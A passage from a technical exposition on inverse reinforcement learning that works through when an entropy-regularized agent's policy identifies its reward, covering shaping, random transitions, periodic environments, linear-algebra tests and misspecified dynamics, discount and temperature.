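The derivation also shows why the proof fails when transitions are random. Suppose action a can lead to either s′ or s″. The equation for h_t(s) must hold for both outcomes, so h_{t+1}(s′) must equal h_{t+1}(s″) (unless γ = 0). Two rewards are then trajectory-equivalent exactly when they differ by shaping with a potential that takes the same value at every possible outcome of an action. But shaping by any potential leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, because the agent responds only to the average Ph_{t+1}.

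### An environment the agent cannot steer

Kim and colleagues give an example of this failure. Whatever the agent does, its next state is drawn uniformly at random from all the states. The reward is c in every state except x\*, where it is c + 10.

Since actions don't affect rewards or transitions, every policy has the same expected reward. The agent therefore maximizes entropy by picking every action with equal probability. A reward of c everywhere gives the same uniform policy and so the same distribution over trajectories. But the two rewards are not trajectory equivalent, because each visit to x\* adds 10 under only one of them.

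This might look like a counterexample to the claim that rewards with the same policy differ only by shaping. The two rewards do differ by shaping, though, once we use the averaged form. Take two states, x\* and y, with two decisions and γ = 0.9. Let the potential be 10 in x\* and 0 in y at the last decision, and 14.5 in x\* and 4.5 in y at the first one. The average potential at the last decision is 5, so the shaping terms at the first decision are

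14.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 10 in x\*,

4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 in y.

At the last decision the terminal potential is zero, so the shaping terms are again 10 and 0, which equal the difference between the two rewards. Over an infinite horizon, constant potentials of 55 in x\* and 45 in y give the same shaping terms.

In this environment, any change to the reward that depends only on the state is averaged shaping, by the same construction. The observer can compare actions within a state but learns nothing about which states the agent prefers, because the agent cannot act on that preference.

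Kim and colleagues leave open which environments with random transitions are weakly identifiable. For rewards that can change over time, the answer follows from the finite-horizon theorem. Suppose some action at time t can lead to either s′ or s″, and the agent still has a decision to make afterwards. Let the potential be 1 in s′ at time t + 1 and 0 elsewhere. Shaping by this potential leaves the policy unchanged, but it adds γᵗ⁺¹ more to the return of a trajectory that passes through s′ than to one that follows the same path and then lands in s″. So weak identifiability holds only if every transition before the last decision is deterministic. Requiring the reward to stay constant over time rules out most of these changes to the reward, so some random environments are weakly identifiable too.

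### The mistaken formula

Kim and colleagues use the example to correct what they call a common misconception, that an entropy-regularized agent's trajectories always have the distribution

p(τ) = (1/Z) · P(s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · … · exp(r(τ)),

with λ = 1. If this were true, their proof would work in any environment. The transition probabilities don't depend on the reward, so they would cancel when we compare two rewards.

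Suppose the agent starts in y in the two-state version of the example, with c = 0 and no discounting. The formula gives trajectories through x\* a weight e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as large as the others, so the agent would land in x\* more than 99.99% of the time, whereas the true probability is one half.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an identity that shows which term is missing. Write L(τ) for the luck along a trajectory, the sum over transitions of the value of the state that the agent reached minus the value it expected:

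L(τ) = Σ [ V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − PV_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) ].

Then, without discounting, the agent's action probabilities satisfy

λ Σ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = r(τ) − V₀(s₀) − L(τ).

The mistaken formula leaves out L(τ), and so attributes reward that came from chance to the agent's choices. In the example with two actions, V₀(y) = 5 + 2 log 2 ≈ 6.39. A trajectory through x\* has a total reward of 10 and luck of 5, so the log probability of its actions is 10 − 6.39 − 5 = −1.39. A trajectory that remains in y has no reward and luck of −5, so the log probability is 0 − 6.39 + 5 = −1.39. Both equal log ¼, so each of the four pairs of actions is equally likely. With deterministic dynamics the agent always reaches the state it expected, so L(τ) = 0 and the exponential formula is correct.

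The mistaken formula also gets the agent's choices wrong. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 can take a sure reward of 0 or toss a fair coin for 0 or 2. The toss is worth 1 on average, so the soft-optimal odds in its favour are e ≈ 2.7 to 1. The formula gives odds of (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.2 to 1 and implies that the agent gets the reward of 2 on 88% of its tosses, as if it could bias the coin.

The exponential distribution over trajectories goes back to a 2008 model by Ziebart and colleagues. In 2010 they replaced it with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the entropy of the agent's choices given the states it has seen. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two models are identical when the dynamics are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer explain that when the dynamics are random, the entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the entropy of the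 transitions, which the agent doesn't choose. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this term "bonus entropy". For example, suppose the coin toss and the sure option both give zero reward. There are three possible trajectories, two of which involve the coin toss. Maximizing trajectory entropy makes all three equally likely, so the agent would toss the coin two thirds of the time. Under causal entropy it would do so half the time.

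The mistake can go unnoticed because the formula is correct for some rewards. Cao and colleagues show that if an analyst fits the version with transition probabilities to unlimited data and allows any time-dependent reward, the result is λ log π_t, up to a constant at each step. Under this reward, all states have the same value at a given time, so random transitions don't affect future value and the formula is correct. But if the analyst allows only weighted sums of a few features, λ log π_t may not be one of them, and the formula can then favour the wrong weights.

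Random transitions also make estimation harder for an analyst who uses the correct model. She could maximize the likelihood of the recorded actions or minimize Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's loss, the gap between the best attainable objective and the total reward in the records. The two methods are equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic, but with random transitions their objectives differ by the average luck in the records, which is zero in expectation but not in a finite sample.

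The gap loss is convex, so the average of two candidate rewards never fits worse than both of them, but the likelihood does not have this guarantee. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the data are a single trajectory in which the agent took a gamble and landed in one of two states. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, is 1.29 for one candidate reward and 1.48 for another, but 1.64 for their average. An algorithm that improves the likelihood in small steps may therefore never reach the best-fitting reward.

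## When does a reward that stays constant over time remove the ambiguity?

Over a finite horizon, the policy leaves one number free for each state at each time step, and most of the rewards consistent with the policy change with time. If the observer knows that the reward is time-homogeneous, meaning that it depends on the state and action but not on the time step, then in many environments the policy determines the reward up to a constant added to every reward.

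This works, for example, in the two-state environment with two decisions and no terminal reward. The even odds at the last decision show that staying and moving have the same reward there, x_A in state A and x_B in state B. If the reward is constant over time, staying and moving also have the same reward at the first decision, so the odds of 4 to 1 in favour of B can come only from the difference between the rewards in B and A one step later. Hence 0.9(x_B − x_A) = ln 4, and x_B is 1.54 higher than x_A, as in the true reward.

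With an infinite horizon, requiring the reward to stay constant over time doesn't reduce the ambiguity, because the theorem for that case already assumes a constant reward. A known end time helps because the agent's last choices depend only on immediate reward, and the observer can compare them with earlier choices, which also depend on future reward.

### What freedom survives

Suppose two rewards that stay constant over time fit the same policy and share the known terminal reward g. By the finite-horizon theorem, their difference d(s,a) equals h_t(s) − γPh_{t+1}(s,a) at every step t, with h_T = 0. At the last decision, d(s,a) = h_{T−1}(s), so the two rewards differ by a function of the state alone, written w(s).

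The difference is the same at every step, so we can put w in place of d at the earlier steps too:

h_t(s) = w(s) + γPh_{t+1}(s,a) for every action a.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. Conversely, if the right-hand side doesn't depend on the action at any step, then w is a shaping term and adding it to the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

We can think of w(s) as a bonus for being in state s. The observer can't detect the bonus if its expected discounted total is the same whatever the agent does. A constant bonus always meets this condition. In the two-state environment no other bonus does, because an agent in A with two decisions left can choose to stay in A or move to B, so w(A) must equal w(B).

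Unlike the assumption that the agent is soft-optimal, the assumption that the reward is constant over time can be tested. The two-state policy has four separate odds, two at each decision, but a constant reward has only three numbers to fit them after setting aside the free constant. If the odds of heading for B were 4 to 1 from A and 2 to 1 from B at the first decision, and even from both states at the last, no constant reward would fit, because both first-decision odds would depend only on the gap between x_B and x_A and so would have to be equal.

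The observer must also know the terminal reward g. If she doesn't, then for any potential h, adding h to g and h − γPh to the reward at every step leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This change to the reward is constant over time, so |S| free numbers remain undetermined.

### Three states

Cao and colleagues work through an environment with three states, A, B and C. The agent can go from A to B or C, but must go from B to A and from C to B. Suppose first that the observer sees the policy in every state at every step, and that γ > 0.

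With one decision left, any w satisfies the condition. With two left, an agent in A collects w(A) + γw(B) if it goes to B and w(A) + γw(C) if it goes to C. These totals must be equal, so w(B) = w(C). With three left, the agent can go to B and then A, or to C and then B. The totals from the next state onwards are w(B) + γw(A) and w(C) + γw(B). Since w(B) = w(C), these are equal only if w(A) = w(B). With three decisions, w must therefore be constant.

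For example, suppose an agent starts in A and gets a bonus of 1 for being there. With two decisions, it collects the bonus once whichever way it goes. With three decisions, it collects the bonus twice by going to B and once by going to C, so without discounting and with λ = 1, the bonus multiplies the odds of choosing B at the first step by e ≈ 2.7.

### Seeing only trajectories that start in A

If every record starts in A, the observer sees the agent act only in A at time 0, only in B or C at time 1, and only in A or B at time 2. From time 3 on, the agent can be in any state, so the observer needs a longer horizon to compare the same choices.

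Since transitions are deterministic, an undetectable w must add up to the same total along every route from A. Cao and colleagues use γ = 1 and a horizon of 7, and count how often each of four routes visits each state.

| Route | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

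The first and third rows are the same. The first, second and fourth rows have determinant −7, so the matrix has rank 3. We can also reach the conclusion by subtracting the first row from the others. The second row gives w(B) − w(C) = 0 and the fourth gives w(A) + w(B) − 2w(C) = 0, so all three values are equal.

The number 7 comes from a general construction. The agent can leave A and return in two steps (through B) or in three (through C and B). Six steps fit three short cycles or two long ones, and one more decision covers the step to the furthest state. In general, if two cycles through the start have lengths R and R′ with no common factor, and every state is within d steps of the start, a horizon of d + RR′ is enough in a deterministic environment with γ > 0. If the agent can stay in its starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough. This gives 2 for the two-state environment, which matches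 the calculation above.

In the three-state environment, five decisions are enough, rather than 7, because the routes ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC visit A, B and C (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) times, and these counts are linearly independent. With four decisions and no discounting, every route visits A twice, so a bonus for being in A is undetectable. With discounting, four decisions are enough, because the route ACBA returns to A one step later than ABAB does, and a later bonus is worth less.

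### Periodic environments

In some environments, an observer can't identify a reward that stays constant over time, however long the horizon. For example, suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right each turn. If it starts on a black square, it will be on a black square at every even time step, whatever route it takes. A bonus of 1 for every black square therefore adds the same total to every route, so it doesn't change the optimal policy.

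An environment like this is *periodic*, meaning that some whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. On the chessboard that number is 2. Cao and colleagues use the same idea to prove that periodicity rules out identification. They split the states into classes that the agent visits in a fixed order, add c to the rewards in one class, and subtract c/γ from the rewards in the next. The two changes cancel after discounting. Over a finite horizon with one starting state, adding any separate constant to each class's rewards would also leave the optimal policy unchanged.

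Kim and colleagues turn this into a criterion. They draw a *domain graph* with one vertex for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever the agent can get from one pair to the next. The graph is *T₀-coverable* if, from some starting pair, the agent can reach every pair in exactly T₀ steps. Their Theorem 2 covers graphs that are strongly connected, meaning that a path leads from any vertex to any other. It has two parts:

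1. If the policy determines the reward up to trajectory equivalence, the graph is T₀-coverable, and the horizon is at least 2T₀, then the policy determines the reward up to a constant.
2. If the graph is not coverable, no horizon is long enough.

Deterministic dynamics and a known starting state guarantee the first condition, as the previous section showed. Kim and colleagues count the horizon in transitions, so a horizon of 2T₀ means 2T₀ + 1 decisions. In the three-state environment T₀ is 5, so their theorem gives a bound of eleven decisions. This is looser than Cao and colleagues' bound of seven, but either is enough to show that some horizon works.

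A strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. If the cycle lengths have no common factor greater than 1, the agent can combine cycles to use up any sufficiently large number of steps, so it can reach any vertex at exactly the right time. Conversely, a graph that is coverable in T₀ steps is also coverable in T₀ + 1, so the starting vertex lies on cycles of both lengths, and consecutive numbers have no common factor greater than 1. Corollary 2 of Kim and colleagues therefore replaces coverability with aperiodicity.

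A single state where the agent can stay put is enough, because it creates a cycle of length 1. If the chess piece could stay on just one square for a turn, it could switch the colour it lands on at every later move, so a bonus for black squares would affect its choices.

Kim and colleagues check for aperiodicity with a 1977 algorithm by Denardo that finds the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows. One way to do this is to measure each vertex's distance from a starting vertex, then compute, for every arrow, the distance of its tail plus 1 minus the distance of its head. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is the period. The states alone have the same period as the state-action pairs, so we can run the test on the three-state environment, with A at distance 0 and B and C at distance 1. The arrows from A give 0, the arrow from B to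 A gives 2, and the arrow from C to B gives 1. The period is therefore 1, and the environment is aperiodic.

The test doesn't determine how long the horizon must be, and it requires a strongly connected graph. For other graphs, coverability is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Kim and colleagues test for coverability by raising the transition matrix to the power of the number of vertices squared and checking that the rows for the starting vertices have no zeros.

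They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze should let it stay still. This is good advice only if the mouse behaves as though it had a fixed number of decisions left and the scientist knows what the mouse expects at the end. If the mouse plans as if the session would never end, one number in the inferred reward remains undetermined for each location, whether or not the mouse can stay still.

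### Random transitions

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and any known terminal reward. They use two conditions.

*Full access* at horizon T means that the agent can be in any state when it makes its last decision, at time T − 1. Their Theorem 3 shows that identification up to a constant requires full access at some horizon. Periodic environments fail this condition, and so does an environment in which the agent leaves its starting state for good. In the second case, the agent collects any bonus in the starting state exactly once, so the bonus doesn't affect its choices.

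*Full action-rank* generalizes the table of visit counts. Each sequence of actions gives a row with the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and full action-rank means that the matrix of these rows has rank |S|. By Theorem 4, full access and full action-rank at the same horizon determine a reward that stays constant over time, up to an added constant.

The unknown in the proof is the soft value at the last decision, which determines the whole reward once g and the last-step policy are given. The soft Bellman equation, λ log π_t = r + γPV_{t+1} − V_t, holds for every action, including unlikely ones. Any sequence of actions from the start therefore gives a linear equation relating V₀(s₀) to the unknown values, weighted by the expected visits. If the matrix of these weights has full rank, there is exactly one solution for each possible V₀(s₀). Every row sums to 1 + γ + … + γ^{T−1},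 so changing V₀(s₀) shifts all the unknown values by the same amount, and this shift is the free constant.

In the previous section's environment, which the agent cannot steer, all rows are the same and the rank is 1 for any horizon. At the other extreme, in every state the agent has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. Weighted combinations of those actions, with negative weights allowed, then reproduce every deterministic move, so Cao and colleagues conclude that the conditions and horizons for deterministic environments also apply here.

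They also state a converse, that the reward remains ambiguous with full access but without full action-rank. This is correct for deterministic transitions but can fail for random ones if the rows come only from fixed sequences of actions, because an agent can also choose its actions based on the states it reaches. Consider three states S, X and Y, a start in S, and three actions. From S, every action leads to X with probability 1/3 and to Y with probability 2/3. From X, the first action leads to S, the second to X and the third to Y. From Y, each action leads with probability 1/2 to each of the two states that it doesn't lead to from X.

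After two steps the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three states, whatever sequence of actions it follows, so with three decisions all rows are the same and the rank is 1. But an agent that lands in X at time 1 chooses directly between S, X and Y, and its odds of choosing each one imply that w is the same in all three. The reward is therefore identified even though the rank condition fails. Identification does imply the rank condition if the rows also include plans whose actions depend on the state. Cao and colleagues allow for such plans earlier in their paper by suggesting that every rule mapping states to actions be treated as a single action.

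### A test by linear algebra

The matrix of visit counts grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, avoid this by keeping the values at every step as unknowns. For each time t, each state that the agent can reach at that time, and each action, they write

r(s,a) + γPv_{t+1}(s,a) − v_t(s) = λ log π_t(a|s),

with v_T = 0. The same r appears at every time step. A constant reward fits the policy if and only if this linear system has a solution, so the same equations test the assumption that the reward is constant.

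Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for r and the values together gives a space of solutions, whose r components are the undetectable changes to the reward. These changes always include the constants, so the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when they form a space of dimension one. In the two-state environment with two decisions, the system has eight equations in eight unknowns and rank 7, so the only remaining freedom is the constant.

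This test takes polynomial time, even with random transitions. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and 15 decisions, it has at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns, while the matrix of visit counts would need a row for each of the 4¹⁴ ≈ 268 million sequences of actions.

Shehab and colleagues ran their test on such grids. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. In an open grid, the reward was identified up to a constant from any starting cell, but not when they removed the possibility of staying in place, as we would expect from the chessboard. They also tried two grids with barriers. In one, the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forced it to travel up the left-hand column first. In both, the rewards along those cells could change without affecting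 the policy.

Knowing more about the reward can make up for such barriers. In the grid with the wall, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of two features, the negative distances to a burger joint and to a charging station. The observer then needs to consider only the undetectable changes to the reward that are also weighted sums of these features. This removed every ambiguity in three of the four landmark placements they tried, and left only the constant undetermined in the fourth. If the landmarks are in opposite corners, for example, the two distances add up to 8 in every cell, so a constant reward is a weighted sum of the features and the constant remains ambiguous.

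### When the reward may change

A constant reward is a strong assumption for an agent whose goals change, such as one that gets thirsty, finds water and then wants to go home. But if the reward can vary freely over time, the policy again leaves the time-dependent potential undetermined. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) looks for assumptions between these two extremes.

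The first assumption is that the reward changes rarely, so the observer should prefer the reward with the fewest switches. The algorithm works backwards from the end. It finds the longest final stretch of time that one constant reward can explain, then repeats this on the remaining time until it reaches the beginning. Each check requires solving a system of linear equations, and bisection keeps the number of checks small.

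The greedy approach finds the solution with the fewest changes here, although that problem is hard in general. If one constant reward explains a stretch, it also explains every shorter stretch inside it, so ending a stretch early can't reduce the number of changes needed later. The proof also requires that whether a constant reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on the values at its end. The published argument for this adjusts only the last reward in the stretch, which would make the reward vary over time. We can repair it by shaping the reward at every step instead. If the end values change by η(s), adding η − γPη to the reward at every step preserves the policy and keeps the reward constant over time.

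They tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five switches at random times, and repeated the test for ten different rewards. The adjusted Rand index in the table measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random guesses.

| Data | Average number of switches found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
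| 8 million trajectories | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 million | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1 million | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The observer needs this much data because she must estimate a separate policy for each time step and allow for the error in each estimate. If visits are spread evenly over the 25 cells, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 observations per cell and time step. For an action with probability 0.2, the paper's error bound on log π is then about 0.14. The true rewards changed at each switch by random amounts of up to 0.1 to 0.4, so a constant reward can often fit the estimated policies within that bound despite a switch. With 8 million trajectories, the bound falls to about 0.02.

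The second assumption is that the reward at every time is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know, with weights that vary over time. If we write the rewards at successive times as the columns of a matrix, the matrix has low rank because there are few features. Minimizing the rank is hard, so the 2025 paper minimizes the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute, over all the rewards that fit the policy.

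In an experiment with one feature for a home cell and one for a water cell, this approach recovered both features more cleanly than an earlier method that modelled the weights as a random walk. The recovered reward also predicted behaviour well in two modified grids. In a grid with barriers, its log-likelihood was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a method restricted to a constant reward.

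Unlike the algorithm for switches, this method isn't guaranteed to find a minimum-rank solution. Even such a solution determines only the space that the features span, because any two independent combinations of the home and water features would fit equally well. The experimenters projected the recovered features onto the true ones before comparing them, which an observer who doesn't know the reward couldn't do.

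## Which assumptions carry the weight?

The most important assumption is the behaviour model, which says that the policy is optimal under entropy regularization. The observer needs it to infer a reward from the policy and cannot use the same policy to check it. The inversion r = λ log π + v − γPv also requires the policy π, the dynamics P, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ, and the reward must depend only on the state and action. A mistake in λ only changes the reward's scale, but a mistake in P or γ can produce a reward with the wrong optimal policy.

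### The exact policy in every state

The recovered reward depends on the logarithm of each action's probability, so its error depends on the relative error in that probability. If the observer estimates 0.02 for an action whose true probability is 0.01, her reward for it is too high by λ log 2 ≈ 0.69λ. Estimating 0.8 instead of 0.4 causes the same error.

The rewards of rare actions are therefore the hardest to estimate. After n visits to a state, the standard error of the estimated log probability is about √((1 − p)/(np)), where p is the true probability. With 1,000 visits, this is 0.06 for p = 0.2 and 0.31 for p = 0.01. With 100 visits, the observer has a 37% chance of never seeing the rarer action. Its estimated reward is then minus infinity unless she sets a minimum probability by hand, in which case that minimum determines the estimate.

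Trajectories don't show the policy in states the agent cannot reach, so they don't constrain the rewards there. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited trajectories reveal the policy everywhere else, because a soft-optimal agent eventually takes every action in every state it can reach. An optimal agent without entropy regularization may never visit some reachable state, in which case the observer learns only that going there would not have increased the agent's return.

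### The dynamics

Cao and colleagues point out that a soft-optimal agent tries every action, so the observer can estimate the transition probabilities P from the same data she uses to estimate the policy. But the P in the formula is the one the agent plans with. If the agent is wrong about its environment, the observer can't recover that P from the recorded transitions, however many she collects.

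An observer with a mistaken P̂ computes λ log π + v − γP̂v, which differs from a reward that fits π by γ(P − P̂)v. This error is proportional to v, so it is zero if she chooses v = 0.

Suppose every move in the two-state environment succeeds, but the observer believes that moves from A to B fail one time in five. With v = (0, 10), she computes the reward for moving from A to B as log 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = −7.42, when the correct value for this v is −9.22. Her other three rewards are right. Under her rewards, leaving B and returning at once earns 8.39 − 0.9 × 7.42 = 1.71 over two steps, compared with 1.48 for staying in B. An ordinary optimizer would therefore go back and forth forever, although under the true reward it should stay in B. A soft-optimal agent would leave B with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2.

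Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a worst-case result for rewards that depend on the next state. If the observer's dynamics differ at all from the true ones, the inferred reward may not have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The proof covers every behaviour model in which the policy depends on the reward only through its average over next states, so a better model of how the agent chooses would not help.

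### The discount factor

As the economists found, for every γ some reward fits the policy, but the observer's choice of γ affects which reward she recovers. If she knows that the reward in the two-state environment does not depend on the action, a probability of 0.8 implies that the reward is (ln 4)/γ higher in B than in A. This difference is 1.40 for γ = 0.99, 1.54 for γ = 0.9 and 2.77 for γ = 0.5. Her assumption rules out only γ = 0, since an agent that ignored the future would have no reason to prefer either action.

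An observer who already knew that the gap was 1.54 could solve the same equation for γ and find 0.9. In general, each extra fact about the reward supplies an equation in γ. Magnac and Thesmar's assumption that some action has the same current value function in two states supplies one such equation. In larger environments, an equation of this kind can have more than one solution, so one extra fact may not determine γ.

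If the observer assumes a wrong discount factor γ̂, the reward she recovers is off by (γ − γ̂)Pv. For example, if γ̂ = 0.99, the agent's γ is 0.9, and v = (0, 20), the recovered reward for every action that leads to B is 1.8 too low. This cuts the odds of heading for B from 4 to 1 to about 0.66 to 1, and an ordinary optimizer would settle in A instead of B.

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount factor always carries this risk unless actions have no effect on transitions. They find this surprising because researchers usually pick γ somewhat arbitrarily. They also suggest an exception for rewards that are nonzero on a single transition, because γ then has no effect on which policy is optimal. That is true if transitions are deterministic, but not in general. Suppose a risky route reaches the rewarded transition on the next step with probability 0.6 and otherwise never reaches it, while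 a safe route always reaches it, but two steps later than the risky route would. The safe route is better if γ² > 0.6, so an agent takes it when γ = 0.9 but not when γ = 0.7.

### The temperature

Using a wrong temperature λ̂ in place of λ multiplies the whole class of fitting rewards by λ̂/λ, because v is arbitrary. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change how each reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only mistake about the agent's behaviour under which the entropy model is certain to rank policies correctly. The scale does matter when the observer compares the reward with something in known units, such as the price of a toll. The result also requires one temperature for all states. If the agent chooses more carefully in some states than in others, a single λ gives rewards in different states the wrong relative size, which can change the ranking of policies.

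### Rewards that depend on the next state

If the reward is a function R(s,a,s′) of the transition, the policy also doesn't determine it beyond S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different next states but not their average for each state and action. For each state and action, R has |S| entries and the average fixes only one combination of them, so S′-redistribution adds |S||A|(|S| − 1) degrees of freedom to the |S| from the potential. In an environment with 10 states and 5 actions, the policy leaves 460 of the 500 degrees of freedom in R undetermined, compared with 10 of the 50 in r(s,a).

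Skalse and colleagues show that even the exact soft action value Q determines R only up to S′-redistribution. An observer who knew Q could compute V and then the average reward for each state and action, r = Q − γPV, but could not determine how the reward varies across next states.

Assuming that the reward has the form r(s,a) removes S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues add that it also rules out some potential shaping, because the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state. This could suggest that a random environment leaves less of r(s,a) ambiguous than the theorem implies. For example, if a move from A to B sometimes fails and leaves the agent in A, Φ(A) must equal Φ(B) for the term to depend only on the state and action.

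Skalse and Abate explain why that inference would be wrong. One can shape the reward with any potential, then use S′-redistribution to replace the shaped reward with its average over next states. Neither step alone necessarily turns one state-action reward into another, but together they give r + h − γPh for any function h of the state. The values of h at the |S| states therefore all remain free, as Cao and colleagues' theorem requires.

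We assume something about a real agent when we say its reward depends only on the state and action. A modeller can always rewrite a transition reward in this form by adding states that record what has just happened but, as Skalse and colleagues note, an observer may have no data on those states. The difference between a transition reward and its average over next states matters only if the dynamics change.

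### Replacing the entropy bonus

Entropy regularization lets the observer convert probabilities into differences in value. Other bonuses can do this too. Suppose that in each state the agent picks probabilities q(a) to maximize

Σₐ q(a)Q(s,a) − Ω(q),

where Ω is differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Entropy regularization is the case Ω(q) = λ Σₐ q(a) log q(a). Strong convexity guarantees a single best q. If that q gives every action positive probability, the first-order condition is

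Q(s,a) = Ωₐ(π) + η(s),

where Ωₐ is the derivative of Ω with respect to q(a), evaluated at the observed policy, and η(s) is the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. The observer knows Ω and π, so she knows the difference in value between any two actions. Eliminating η gives

r(s,a) = v(s) − γPv(s,a) − ψₐ(π), with ψₐ(π) = Σ_b π(b)Ω_b(π) − Ωₐ(π) − Ω(π).

This has the same form as the economists' equation for general shock distributions. With an entropy bonus, −ψₐ reduces to λ log π(a|s). For any other such bonus, ψₐ still depends only on the observed policy, so it cancels when we subtract one reward that fits the policy from another, and the difference is again h − γPh.

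Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same conclusion in an appendix. Their formula for the reward has Ωₐ(π) in place of −ψₐ(π), which omits two terms that depend on the state but not on the action. With entropy these terms add up to the constant λ, so the omission is harmless. For other choices of Ω their sum can vary between states, and the reward from the formula may then not reproduce the policy. Their identifiability claim still holds, because the omitted terms are the same for every reward that fits the policy.

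The requirement that every action have positive probability is restrictive because some bonuses don't guarantee it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a bonus guarantees it if its slope becomes infinite as probabilities approach zero. Entropy has this property, but the *sparse Tsallis entropy*, (λ/2)(1 − Σₐ q(a)²), does not, even though it corresponds to a strongly convex, differentiable Ω. With two actions whose values differ by d, the agent takes the better one with probability ½ + d/(2λ) while d is below λ. Once d reaches λ, the other action has probability zero.

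In the two-state environment with λ = 1, a reward of 0.5 in B gives d = 0.45, so the agent heads for B with probability 0.725 and the observer can recover d exactly. The original reward of 1.54 gives d = 1.39, so the agent always heads for B. The observer can then conclude only that d is at least 1, because the first-order condition for an action the agent never takes is an inequality, as it is for an ordinary optimizer.

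The 2023 paper shows that the observer also can't identify the reward up to shaping if a safety constraint limits the agent's behaviour. If the agent must keep its expected discounted total of some cost c(s,a) within a limit, and the limit binds, it behaves as if its reward were r − μc for some μ ≥ 0. The observer can recover r − μc up to shaping, but without knowing μ she can't separate the reward from the penalty.

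### Five agents with the same policy

The same policy can imply very different rewards depending on how the agent chooses actions. In the table, each agent acts in the two-state environment and heads for B with probability 0.8 from either state. The reward is 0 in A and doesn't depend on the action, except in the last row.

| Agent | Reward in B that produces this policy |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, λ = 1, γ = 0.9 | 1.54 |
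| Boltzmann-rational, λ = 1, γ = 0.9 | 1.54 |
| Sparse Tsallis bonus, λ = 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.4, γ = 0.9 | Any positive number |
| Soft-optimal, λ = 1, γ = 0 | None, but a reward 1.39 higher for heading to B than for heading to A works |

A *Boltzmann-rational* agent uses the softmax rule but applies it to the action values of an ordinary optimizer, so it places no value on its own future randomness. Let Q\* and V\* be the ordinary optimal values. The most likely action has Q\* = V\*, so

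Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s) = λ log( π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s) ).

The observer can compute the right-hand side, and the inversion gives λ log(π/max π) + v − γPv. Skalse and colleagues prove that this model leaves the same ambiguity as the entropy model, but the two models do not generally assign the same rewards to a policy. Their formulas differ by λ log max_b π(b|s), which is a function of the state. In the example, this term is the same in A and B, so the table shows the same number in both rows.

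An *epsilon-greedy* agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of all the actions at random. With two actions and ε = 0.4, it takes the better one with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, whether the reward in B is 0.01 or 1,000. Because the policy gives every action positive probability, the formula still produces a reward, and the observer has no sign that its size comes from ε. Rolland and colleagues exclude epsilon-greedy and deterministic agents from their result because such policies show which action is best but not by how much.

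The agent in the last row cares only about immediate reward. Every soft-optimal policy π is also soft-optimal for such an agent with reward λ log π, so the observer cannot tell from one policy whether the agent plans ahead. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a myopic agent because they use the mistaken formula for the probability of a trajectory.

A single policy cannot refute the entropy model if the observer allows every reward. Skalse and Abate note that the same holds for the Boltzmann-rational model, so a perfect fit is no evidence for either model.

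Behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward and the behaviour model. An agent that maximizes r and an agent that minimizes −r behave identically, so if the behaviour model is also unknown, even the sign of the reward is undetermined. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an algorithm that learns both from one stream of behaviour and prefers the simplest combination always admits degenerate solutions.

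### When the behaviour model is wrong

If the entropy model is correct and the environment doesn't change, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate derive this as a corollary in their 2022 paper, and then ask how far the agent may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward fails each of two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same ordinary optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the conditions that guarantee each standard is met when the observer knows P and γ.

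| Model the observer assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
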